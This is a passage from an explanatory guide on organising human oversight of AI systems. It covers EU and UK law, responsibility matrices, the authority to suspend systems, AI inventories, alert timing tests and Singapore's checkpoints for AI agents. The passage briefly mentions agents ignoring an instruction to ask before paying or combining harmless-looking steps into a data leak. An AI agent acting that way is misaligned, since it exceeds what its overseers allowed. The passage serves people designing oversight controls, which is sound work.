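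Other changes affect oversight indirectly. The Commission can now limit Article 14 for some regulated products if the law on those products gives equal protection. The European Parliament and Council also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including those on human oversight, into the machinery rules by August 2028. It does not have to carry over Article 26, so the duty to appoint competent overseers may not apply to machinery.

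The amendment also covers deployers that become providers, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Such a company has to meet Article 14 itself, which is difficult without knowing how the chatbot fails. The original provider must therefore disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company should check the supplier's terms for this restriction before adapting a system.

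### Harmonised standards

Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but gives few technical details. Harmonised standards are meant to supply them. These are European standards that the Commission requests from the standards bodies and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a system conforms to one, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though this presumption of conformity can be rebutted. A provider may demonstrate compliance in another way, but it then can't rely on the presumption and has to make the full case itself.

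The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its counterpart for electrical standards, CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2025 they announced a faster procedure, which they described as exceptional and temporary (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

One standard has since come out, covering quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The European Parliament dates its publication to October 2026, and the draft was CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). A quality management system can help a provider design oversight measures consistently, but Article 17 requires it separately, and meeting that requirement creates no presumption of conformity with Article 14. Neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even though CEN has adopted that standard.

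The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 7 October. DIN sells the draft and publishes only the contents list for free. The headings include "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict", "Testing for automation bias" and "Safe state transition", so the draft at least addresses several matters that Article 14 leaves vague. The headings don't show how demanding its requirements are.

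The standard may be less useful to deployers. *AI trustworthiness framework*, StandICT.eu's summary of the standard's scope, describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. ISO/IEC 42105, the draft international guidance, might help deployers more, but it would not create a presumption of conformity unless the EU made it a harmonised standard.

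### AESIA's governance model

While the standards are unfinished, AESIA's guide of December 2025 offers non-binding advice. AESIA developed it with participants in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the Act's requirements under supervision. The guide calls IT governance "key" to human oversight of high-risk systems, and considers it especially critical once a system is in use. Its governance model has four parts:

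- an organisational structure that includes everyone involved in the system's life cycle, such as business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors;
- procedures for supervising the system from its conception to its daily use, including the two-person check where that applies;
- risk management, with regular assessments of the system's risks and impact;
- training in the system's design, its monitoring interfaces and the governance model itself, followed by an evaluation of what people have learned.

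The provider runs such a governance model during development and gives the deployer guidance for the period of use, which the deployer adapts to its own structure and procedures. AESIA gives the example of an insulin pump whose AI system proposes doses. The organisation brings together people to cover treatment, technical support and risk. Its procedures set out how they monitor a patient's readings, respond to alerts and validate each dose before the patient takes it. Patients are trained too, and everyone needs to take particular care when a new version of the AI model or its data is introduced.

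The training would have helped Poland's advisers, but the model leaves out decision rights. If the doctors want to suspend the pump and the business managers do not, a multidisciplinary structure does not determine who has the final say. AESIA also lists 32 items of documentation, but having them all, like having an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would not show that the overseers catch errors.

Article 14 of the Act requires only that oversight measures match the risk. AESIA's guide goes further and usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It advises against relying on later correction because some harm is hard to reverse.

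### Data protection law and US federal policy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many AI decisions, whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

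These restrictions do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, a phrase that comes from regulators' guidance rather than Article 22. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore cannot rely on a final human signature if the decision was in effect based on the score alone.

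A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a human reviewer, so it may be tempted to add one who does very little. The AI Act does not create this incentive, because adding a reviewer does not change a system's classification.

The GDPR matters most for the invented insurer. Refusing to pay for a damaged roof probably affects a customer significantly, so the insurer would have to justify automated refusals, perhaps as necessary for the insurance contract. It would also have to offer a human review on request. But such reviews would catch only some of the 60 wrong decisions a day, because customers who were paid too much are unlikely to complain, and others may not realise that the refusal was a mistake.

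The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, and its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act is also more permissive than EU law, keeping the general restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations may fully automate other significant decisions if they inform people and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result.

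In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies but not for private companies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight, train the people who operate the system and, where practicable, have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. They had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using a system that does not comply. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

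### What counts as effective oversight

None of these laws gives a measurable standard for oversight. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risk, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain. Other important terms, such as "necessary" competence and "proportionate" measures, are also undefined.

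The Act's open wording makes sense because an insulin pump and an exam-scoring system need different kinds of oversight, and a single legal threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But open wording also makes weak oversight hard to challenge. Suppose the insurer's system were high-risk and its overseers caught 15 of the 60 wrong decisions each day. The insurer could use the Act's wording to argue that checking more claims would be disproportionate, and a regulator could use the same wording to argue that 45 uncorrected errors a day are too many.

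The Commission's guidelines may narrow the disagreement. The 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the provisions they must cover, alongside Article 14, but set no deadline for this part. For now, an organisation has to choose its own measure of effectiveness, such as the share of wrong decisions that overseers catch, and be ready to defend it.

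## Who decides, who watches and who may stop the system

The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, but it does not list the decisions that this authority covers. An organisation has to settle that itself, preferably before anything goes wrong. At least six decisions need an owner:

- approving a use, which means allowing the system to do a particular job;
- accepting the remaining risk, which means living with the errors that continue despite all precautions;
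- changing the model or its settings, such as the confidence score below which a claim goes to a person;
- overriding the output in a single case;
- suspending the system;
- restarting it.

Approving a use and accepting its risk are separate decisions, though they can look like one. At the invented insurer, the head of claims may be right that the system suits household claims, but only the board can decide that 60 wrong decisions a day are tolerable. The decision to restart a system is also easy to overlook. When the claims operations manager suspended the system after the storm, pressure to switch it back on began within days. If nobody holds the right to restart a system, whoever pushes hardest will probably decide.

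The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU agency, gives guidance on these roles at insurers in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which is addressed to national supervisors. The opinion covers insurance systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which would include the invented insurer's. Board members are responsible for the overall use of AI and need to know enough about how their organisation uses it. The compliance and audit functions verify that this use is lawful. An insurer may also appoint an AI officer, set up a committee or outsource some oversight work, but it remains responsible. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and adds no new requirements. Under the opinion, insurers should write down roles and escalation procedures, but it does not specify who may suspend or restart a system.

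### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix is a table that shows how each role takes part in each decision. The usual form is the RACI matrix, named after four kinds of involvement. The responsible person (R) does the work. The accountable person (A) has the final say and answers for the result. Consulted people (C) give advice beforehand, and informed people (I) hear about the decision afterwards. In Weill's terms, an A marks a decision right and a C marks an input right.

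Each decision should have exactly one accountable person, since people who share accountability can each assume that the other will act. Walker and Fallon Smith, an internal auditor and the founder of an AI company, write in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA that nobody is accountable if several people claim shared accountability.

Suppose the invented insurer bought its system from a supplier. The head of claims is the executive owner, and the overseers are the claims operations manager and the reviewers who check individual claims. The matrix could look like this:

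| Decision | Board | Executive owner | Overseers | IT operations | Risk and compliance | Internal audit | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a use | I | A, R | C | C | C | I | C |
| Accept the remaining risk | A | R | C | I | C | I | – |
| Change the model or settings | – | A | C | R | C | I | R |
| Override a case | – | I | A, R | – | I | – | – |
| Suspend the system | I | I | A, R | I | I | I | I |
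| Restart the system | I | A | C | R | C | I | C |

The row for suspension contains no C because consultation takes time, and the system keeps deciding claims in the meantime. Restarting is less urgent, so the head of claims first consults the overseers, the supplier, and risk and compliance. If the system can restart only with an error rate above the board's 4% limit, the decision returns to the board, because restarting would mean accepting more risk.

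A column headed "Overseers" is too vague for daily use because it covers several people. The insurer has to add that the reviewer handling a claim is accountable for overriding the system on that claim, and that the claims operations manager, or a named deputy when the manager is away, is accountable for suspending the system.

A person can be assigned a role in the matrix without knowing enough to carry it out. Walker and Fallon Smith cite 2024 figures that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority collected from financial firms, in which 75% used AI and 46% had only a partial understanding of their systems. They also cite a Deloitte study in which 66% of board directors had limited or no knowledge of AI. Deloitte sells advice on such matters, and the figures concern general understanding, not who has the right to stop a system. Still, a board that understands little about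 AI will struggle to judge whether a 4% error limit is reasonable.

The matrix also doesn't give people the authority it records. Poland's employment services could have listed client advisers as accountable for overrides, but advisers whose local managers banned overrides would still not have been allowed to make them.

### The three lines model

An organisation also needs people who check how others use their authority. Many companies, especially in finance, use the three lines model for this, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line runs the business and manages the risks it creates. The second line, typically risk management and compliance, gives the first line expert support and monitors and challenges its work. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two independently and reports to the board. It should therefore not take decisions that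 it will later examine, which is why it has no A, R or C in the insurer's matrix.

Overseers can work in different lines. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes them as typically either subject experts or people trained to detect AI failures. A claims reviewer is a subject expert and belongs to operations. An analyst who compares error rates between groups of customers could work in operations or risk management, while a compliance officer who checks that legal duties are met belongs to risk and compliance. Internal auditors should test whether the overseers catch errors, but in this scheme they do not oversee the claims system themselves.

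The drawback of placing claims reviewers in operations is that they work for the manager whose volume targets they disrupt by holding up claims. Robodebt's staff were in this position. Moving the reviewers to risk and compliance would make them more independent, but it would also take them further from the daily work, and that department would be running a control it is supposed to challenge. A reasonable compromise is to leave reviewers in operations, let them report concerns directly to risk and compliance, and keep claim volumes out of their appraisals.

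The EU's code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, divides responsibility in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these companies must assign risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, risk assurance, and risk oversight. The first three correspond roughly to operations, risk management and internal audit, and the fourth to the board. The code also requires companies to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A responsibility matrix has no column for resources, so the insurer would have to record them separately.

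### Stopping the system without prior approval

The main reason to let overseers stop a system without asking is that it can keep doing harm while they wait for approval. After the storm, the insurer's system got about 140 claims wrong a day. If the claims operations manager had needed approval from an executive who was away for two days, customers would have received about 280 more wrong decisions. An unnecessary suspension also harms customers, since each day leaves 1,600 of them waiting. But they eventually get a decision, whereas a customer whose claim is wrongly refused may never discover the mistake.

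The executive who would approve a suspension may have reasons to refuse it. The head of claims is responsible for the backlog and the budget, and both get worse as soon as the system stops. The overseer knows more about the errors and has less to lose from a suspension.

Walker and Fallon Smith want someone senior to own the system's performance from end to end and have the authority to "press the kill-switch". This is sensible as long as someone else has that authority too. The head of claims and the claims operations manager can both have the right to suspend the system if each can use it without the other's agreement. The matrix still needs a single A to show who has to answer if nobody acts.

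Some systems cannot be stopped unless something else takes over their work. An air traffic controller who disables a faulty tool, for example, still needs another way to guide aircraft in flight. In such cases, the overseer's authority should include switching to a backup.

Overseers with the authority to stop a system will sometimes stop it wrongly, even if they follow the rules. If the insurer's true error rate stays at its usual 3%, the daily sample of 200 claims will still exceed the 4% limit, with nine or more errors, on about one day in seven. An overseer who suspended the system on those days would be acting reasonably on the available evidence, but each suspension would be a mistake because the true error rate had not risen.

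Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, argues that management has to prepare, encourage and safeguard the people who may intervene, because permission alone is not enough. Herrmann relies mainly on close contact between these employees and the human resources department, but a written rule would protect them better. The insurer could promise that nobody will suffer in pay, appraisal or promotion for suspending the system in good faith, and that any review will judge the decision by what the overseer knew at the time. It could also charge the cost of the backlog to the head of claims, so overseers do not have to defend it in their own budget. The promise should not cover someone who stops the system out of spite or ignores a clear instruction about when to use the backup.

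Alongside this protection, Herrmann wants organisations to examine whether interventions were reasonable and whether the people with a veto have the skills to use it. Such a review should include cases where someone should have stopped the system but nobody did. Otherwise, overseers will notice that they are questioned only when they intervene.

Herrmann adds that an intervention affects other employees, who may not know whether it is still in force. If IT operations at the insurer restarted its servers without knowing about the suspension, the system might start deciding claims again. The people marked I in the suspension row therefore need to hear when a suspension starts and when it ends.

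### Documenting oversight in four domains

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting such arrangements. An organisation first describes the task and its risks, the AI system and its known failure modes, and the people who use it and the rules they work under. It then describes each relevant type of oversight (real-time, systemic or compliance), including the overseers' skills, authority, responsibilities, goals, tools and reporting channels. Finally, it sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

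Members of the research group with expertise in each field completed the template for four domains, with these results for the authority to intervene:

| Domain | Who handles single outputs | Who may suspend or disable the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A hiring manager, who may ignore the AI system's score | A technician or a compliance officer |
| Air traffic control | Controllers, who may override recommendations | Controllers and their supervisors; compliance staff may also suspend systems |
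| Automated insulin delivery | The patient, or sometimes a parent or school nurse | The same people, at any time |
| Head CT scans | The reporting radiologist, who may override the AI output or stop displaying it | Senior radiologists and clinical safety teams, among others |

In these cases, people's authority to stop the system roughly matches how urgently they may need to stop it. A patient whose blood sugar is falling cannot wait for a clinic to open, so the patient can switch off the automation. The hiring manager has no right to switch the system off, but can ignore a doubtful score and assess the applicant independently.

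The hiring system rates recorded interviews from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. They do not say which two they mean, and the completed template lists three roles: hiring manager, technician and compliance officer.

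The problem could arise between the technician and the compliance officer. The technician monitors scores for different groups of applicants, and the compliance officer judges whether a reported difference is unfair. Either may stop the system, each is supposed to warn the other, and the template leaves both to use their own discretion. The technician could send a warning and wait for a verdict while the compliance officer assumes that the technician would already have stopped the system if the fault were serious. The organisation could prevent this by requiring the technician to stop the system when the difference passes a set threshold and leaving the compliance officer to investigate afterwards.

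This problem also occurs outside hiring. The air traffic case lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk, and the CT case lists diffusion of responsibility among the people who look for patterns across many scans. Having several overseers can therefore weaken oversight if nobody has settled who must act.

The four cases show that the template can reveal such gaps on paper, but they do not show that organisations using it catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues also found that detailed answers required people who do the work, technical experts, and specialists in AI governance and ethics, which makes the exercise fairly expensive for a small organisation. The template has an entry for who may halt a system but none for who may restart it or accept its remaining risk, so it works best alongside a responsibility matrix.

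### What to secure from suppliers

A deployer that buys its AI system depends on the provider for much of its control over that system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the amended law, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The article does not require such an agreement between provider and deployer, so deployers have to negotiate their own terms.

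EIOPA expects insurers to obtain adequate information and assurances about a bought system's capabilities, limitations and training data. If the supplier's intellectual property rights get in the way, the insurer should compensate with measures such as contract clauses, external audits or its own testing. For the invented insurer, the contract should cover at least four things:

- Log access: the insurer can export the record of every decision, with its input data and model version, without asking the supplier. This access continues for an agreed period after the contract ends.
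- Change notices: the supplier announces every change to the model or its settings in advance. The insurer can test the new version on old claims and keep the previous version until the test is complete.
- Documentation: the supplier discloses known failure modes and test results, and updates them with each version.
- Stopping: the insurer can suspend the system at any time without the supplier's consent or a penalty, and still has access to unfinished claims.

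Change notices should cover even updates that seem harmless. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarms for patients on the ward. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has changed the alarm system, but its alarms may become less reliable because its developers tested it with the old risk scores. The hospital would need to know about the update early enough to test both systems together.

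A small deployer may be unable to get all these terms from a large supplier. It should probably insist on the right to stop the system. Without logs or notices, it can still test the system with its own cases, but the results are of little use if it cannot act on them.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Deciding who may change a system needs particular care, because some changes give a deployer all the duties of a provider. Under Article 25, this happens if the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the invented insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system if it adapted its claims system to set individual prices for life insurance.

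A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it was not planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes are likely to be substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system on recent applications, or lowers its shortlist cut-off through a menu the supplier provides.

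The answer depends largely on which changes the supplier's assessment anticipated, so the contract should list the settings a deployer may adjust and the range allowed for each. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests the guidelines should also cover changes to human oversight, since these can alter a system's risks. A deployer that wants to save money by removing a second reviewer should therefore check the legal consequences first. This is one reason the insurer's matrix requires staff to consult risk and compliance before any change.

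A different test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of Commission guidelines, explains that a modification can create a new model if it uses a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few deployers will come close to that threshold.

### Whether overseers take the blame

Critics object that naming an overseer can mainly provide someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the operators at Chernobyl, the human driver in a crash of one of Uber's autonomous cars, and the pilots of Air France flight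 447. On the Air France flight, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. The article argues that a human in the loop can similarly shift liability from the providers of AI systems to the people who use them.

Experiments offer some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague, and about a harmful mistake that nobody could trace to either of them. They held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI system. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. One study suggests this was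 because people saw the AI system as less autonomous and so less able to have acted differently.

These were imagined situations, and the employee was a teammate rather than an overseer. Other research has had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both members made an error, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. The human therefore does not always get the blame, but an overseer has good reason to worry about it.

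The usual view is that people should be accountable only for what they had the power, knowledge and time to prevent. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, and a support system limited some of them to four, two or one of the six possible actions. The participants' judgments of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change with the number of options. A company therefore has to assign responsibility to the designers explicitly when the design leaves an overseer with little choice, because it cannot assume that people will hold the designers more responsible.

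At the insurer, reviewers can be held responsible for how carefully they check the daily sample, but not for the about 54 wrong decisions a day that they never see. The board is responsible for the error rate it accepted, the head of claims for the reviewers' caseload, and the supplier for any fault it knew about and did not disclose.

Under this reply, managers could escape accountability by keeping their own control vague. The insurer can prevent this by making the head of claims accountable for any gap in the matrix. The insurer also does not need to find one person to blame for every error. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company can bear responsibility even though no individual made the decision that caused the harm. EIOPA likewise holds insurers ultimately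 responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy.

An internal responsibility matrix cannot stop customers, journalists or courts from blaming the person closest to the error. Overseers are better protected from blame if the organisation also keeps dated records of their requests for more time, better information or a suspension of the system, and of who refused them.

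## Matching the kind of oversight to each system

An organisation needs an inventory of its AI systems, including AI agents and the AI features in software it has bought, before it can decide how closely people should watch each one. A responsibility matrix doesn't help with systems that are missing from the inventory.

### The inventory

APRA (2026), the regulator of Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, expects firms to keep an inventory of both their AI tools and the uses they make of them. A list of tools alone is too coarse. Staff might use the same chatbot to summarise meetings and to draft letters refusing claims, and the letters need much closer oversight. Each use should therefore have its own entry. The invented insurer's entry for its claims system could look like this:

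| Field | Entry | Why it matters for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide household claims | Reveals uses that nobody approved |
| Owner | Head of claims | Shows who answers for the system |
| Model version | 4.2, since 3 March | Helps link a rise in errors to an update |
| Data | Claim forms, photos, policy records, repair prices | Shows which faulty input could cause errors |
| Permissions | Read policies, order payments | Sets the limits of possible harm |
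| Overseer | Claims operations manager, with a named deputy | Shows who must act on a problem |
| Stopping method | Switch in the claims software; new claims go to staff; last test on 12 May | Lets the overseer act without looking for instructions |

The date of the last test is worth including because few organisations seem to test regularly whether they can stop their AI systems. In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security and related fields, published in May, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly (ISACA, 2026).

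AI agents need more detail because they act through accounts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that each agent have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should also record whether the agent acts independently or for a particular user. A central system should issue these identities and track their permissions to prevent what IMDA calls "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management.

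Such a system also makes unapproved agents easier to find, since an automated account that it did not issue stands out. IT staff can find other unapproved tools by comparing the inventory with network traffic to AI services, software purchases, expense claims and installed browser extensions. They also have to ask suppliers, because an update can add AI to software that the organisation approved years ago. Employees will probably report more tools if managers promise not to punish them. But all these methods find a tool only after someone has started using it. APRA criticised firms that relied mainly on policies or later detection and had no technical means of blocking unapproved tools.

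Public audits have found gaps and errors in AI inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently met its requirement to report its uses of AI. According to the news site MeriTalk, the agency published no inventories from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026. In an earlier audit, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Some left out required details, such as the stage a system had reached, and two listed systems that turned out not to be AI. These audits concern official reporting, so some agencies may have kept better lists internally.

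Surveys of companies suggest similar gaps, though the firms behind them sell related services. In the consultancy Protiviti's *AI Pulse* survey (2026), 53% of large organisations reported full visibility of their employees' AI tools, while 68% of mid-sized ones reported partial visibility or none. A Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the vendor Strata found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their AI agents, and another 32% had records that they did not update in real time.

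Confidence is a poor guide to whether an inventory of AI agents is complete. In a 2026 survey that the vendor Token Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. If the same people answered both questions, at least half were highly confident and had also found unknown agents. The 82% also depends on how hard organisations look, since those that never search won't find any.

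### Choosing among three categories

The contents list that DIN publishes for prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight, names three categories of measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Going by these names, retrospective review means that people examine decisions after they have taken effect. With alert-triggered intervention, the system runs alone until an alert prompts an overseer to look at a case or a trend. With continuous monitoring, a person watches the system the whole time it runs.

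The choice of oversight depends on risk, reversibility, autonomy and volume. The greater the likely harm, the more oversight is justified. If staff can easily undo an action, they can check it later, but an irreversible action needs a check beforehand or a very fast response. A more autonomous system is more likely to build on its own mistakes, as when an agent invents a stock figure and then orders goods based on it. High volume limits how much attention staff can give each case.

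Retrospective review suits frequent, minor actions that staff can undo. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. It then set three tiers:

- The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer later audits a sample.
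- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, although IMDA gives no error rates to show how well it works. Dayos also puts access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but cannot undo the copying of a confidential file in the meantime. An organisation should therefore judge whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

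Alert-triggered intervention suits systems that handle too many cases for people to watch but whose serious errors leave a detectable sign. The insurer could use it for payments far above the usual cost of similar damage. Continuous monitoring suits work in which irreversible harm can follow within minutes. An air traffic controller using an AI tool to help keep aircraft apart has to watch the traffic constantly, and can do so because each controller handles a limited number of aircraft.

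The EDPS considers that real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. But the insurer also needs retrospective review, such as its daily sample of decided claims, because the 60 wrong decisions it usually makes each day trigger no alert.

Many organisations also have people approve AI actions in advance. In the ISACA poll, 36% of respondents said people approved most AI actions before they took effect, 26% said people reviewed selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said people stepped in only when alerted. The other responses included 20% who did not know. Advance approval is not one of the three categories named in the draft standard, but an organisation can combine it with any of them.

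### The timing test

Alert-triggered intervention prevents harm only if the overseer finishes in time. An organisation can test this with a simple inequality:

time to detect + time waiting + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Timing starts when the system makes the faulty decision. Waiting time is how long the alert stays in a queue before someone opens it. The draft standard's "Reaction timeframe" clause may call for a similar comparison.

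Suppose that, after a faulty update, the invented insurer's system misreads some repair prices and overpays those claims tenfold. A software check flags one of these payments 15 minutes after the decision. A reviewer opens the alert 90 minutes later, takes 12 minutes to decide that the payment is wrong and blocks it in another 3. The block therefore comes 120 minutes after the decision, which is two hours early if the money leaves after four hours, but too late if payment is instant, because the money has gone before the check flags it.

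Waiting takes up 90 of the 120 minutes. Halving the reviewer's decision time would save only 6 minutes and probably cause more mistakes, so the insurer would gain more from having another reviewer on duty.

The figures should also come from a bad day, since an average can hide long delays. If the check flags a payment at 6 p.m. and the next reviewer starts at 9 a.m., nobody sees the alert for 15 hours, but the money leaves at 9.45 p.m. The insurer would need an evening reviewer or a rule that holds flagged payments overnight. Long delays may be common with AI agents. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Zenity, found that detecting and responding to incidents with agents took hours or days.

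Many organisations could not complete the calculation. In the ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. These are staff estimates, and a real attempt could take longer.

### When a system fails the test

An organisation can sometimes pass the test by improving its alerts or adding staff. If the harm is instant, neither will help, and the organisation has to change what the system may do. It can delay the action, limit its size, make it reversible or leave it to people.

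A delay is often the simplest choice. Most customers will hardly notice if the insurer holds every payment for four hours. The insurer might exempt small emergency payments, though, because the wait would matter to a family that needs a hotel room after a fire.

That exemption is safe only if the insurer limits both individual payments and their total. It could make payments of up to €500 instantly and hold anything larger, but a fault that overpaid 300 claims by €400 each would still cost €120,000, even if no single payment exceeded €500. IMDA describes a total limit at Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action that exceeds the agent's authority.

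Making an action reversible can be difficult. The insurer could reserve the right to reclaim overpayments, but some customers will already have spent the money on repairs. Trying to recover money can also harm people, as it did under Robodebt. Reversal works better when the burden falls on the organisation, for example when it can restore the old version of a customer's record.

If none of these measures is enough, the organisation should not automate the action. The AI system can still do part of the work, such as collecting the documents for a claim and drafting a decision. This takes more staff time, and people make mistakes too, so it makes most sense where an error would be severe and irreversible.

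### Checkpoints in Singapore's framework

AI agents complicate the choice of oversight because a single task can include both harmless and dangerous actions. An agent handling a complaint might read the customer's file, draft a reply, send it and issue a refund. IMDA's framework therefore sets checkpoints for particular actions within a task. The framework is guidance, and IMDA revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its latest version dates from May 2026, with an update in June.

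IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or for failures. At the fourth, the agent acts without approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

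Checkpoints should come before four sorts of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain price.

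The checkpoint for unusual behaviour is the hardest of these to implement, because the organisation needs a record of normal behaviour and software that detects departures from it. The other checkpoints can be fixed rules, which IMDA generally prefers to instructions in a prompt. An agent may fail to follow an instruction to ask before paying, but it cannot pay if the payment system blocks every request that a person has not approved.

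IMDA also advises organisations to deny an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. A missing approver then causes delay instead of harm, if waiting is safe. Few organisations appear to be this strict. Only 11% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security said that their organisation automatically blocked actions that exceeded an agent's scope. Another 38% said that theirs required human approval for such actions, and 24% said that it required only logging.

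### Whether to approve every step

The main argument for having a person validate every action, as AESIA usually recommends for high-risk systems, is that approval does not depend on an alert. A wrong claim that looks normal will pass any automated check, but a person who has to approve it has a chance to notice the mistake before it takes effect. Approval also passes the timing test, because nothing happens until the person decides.

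IMDA replies that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. At the insurer, for example, approving 2,000 claims a day at 12 minutes each would take 400 hours, but the staff can handle only 400 claims, or 80 hours. If an agent took 20 steps per claim and each needed approval, the staff would face 40,000 requests a day, and people who get that many tend to approve them out of habit. Reviewers who approve steps one at a time can also miss a danger that comes from the combination, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then sends an ordinary-looking email.

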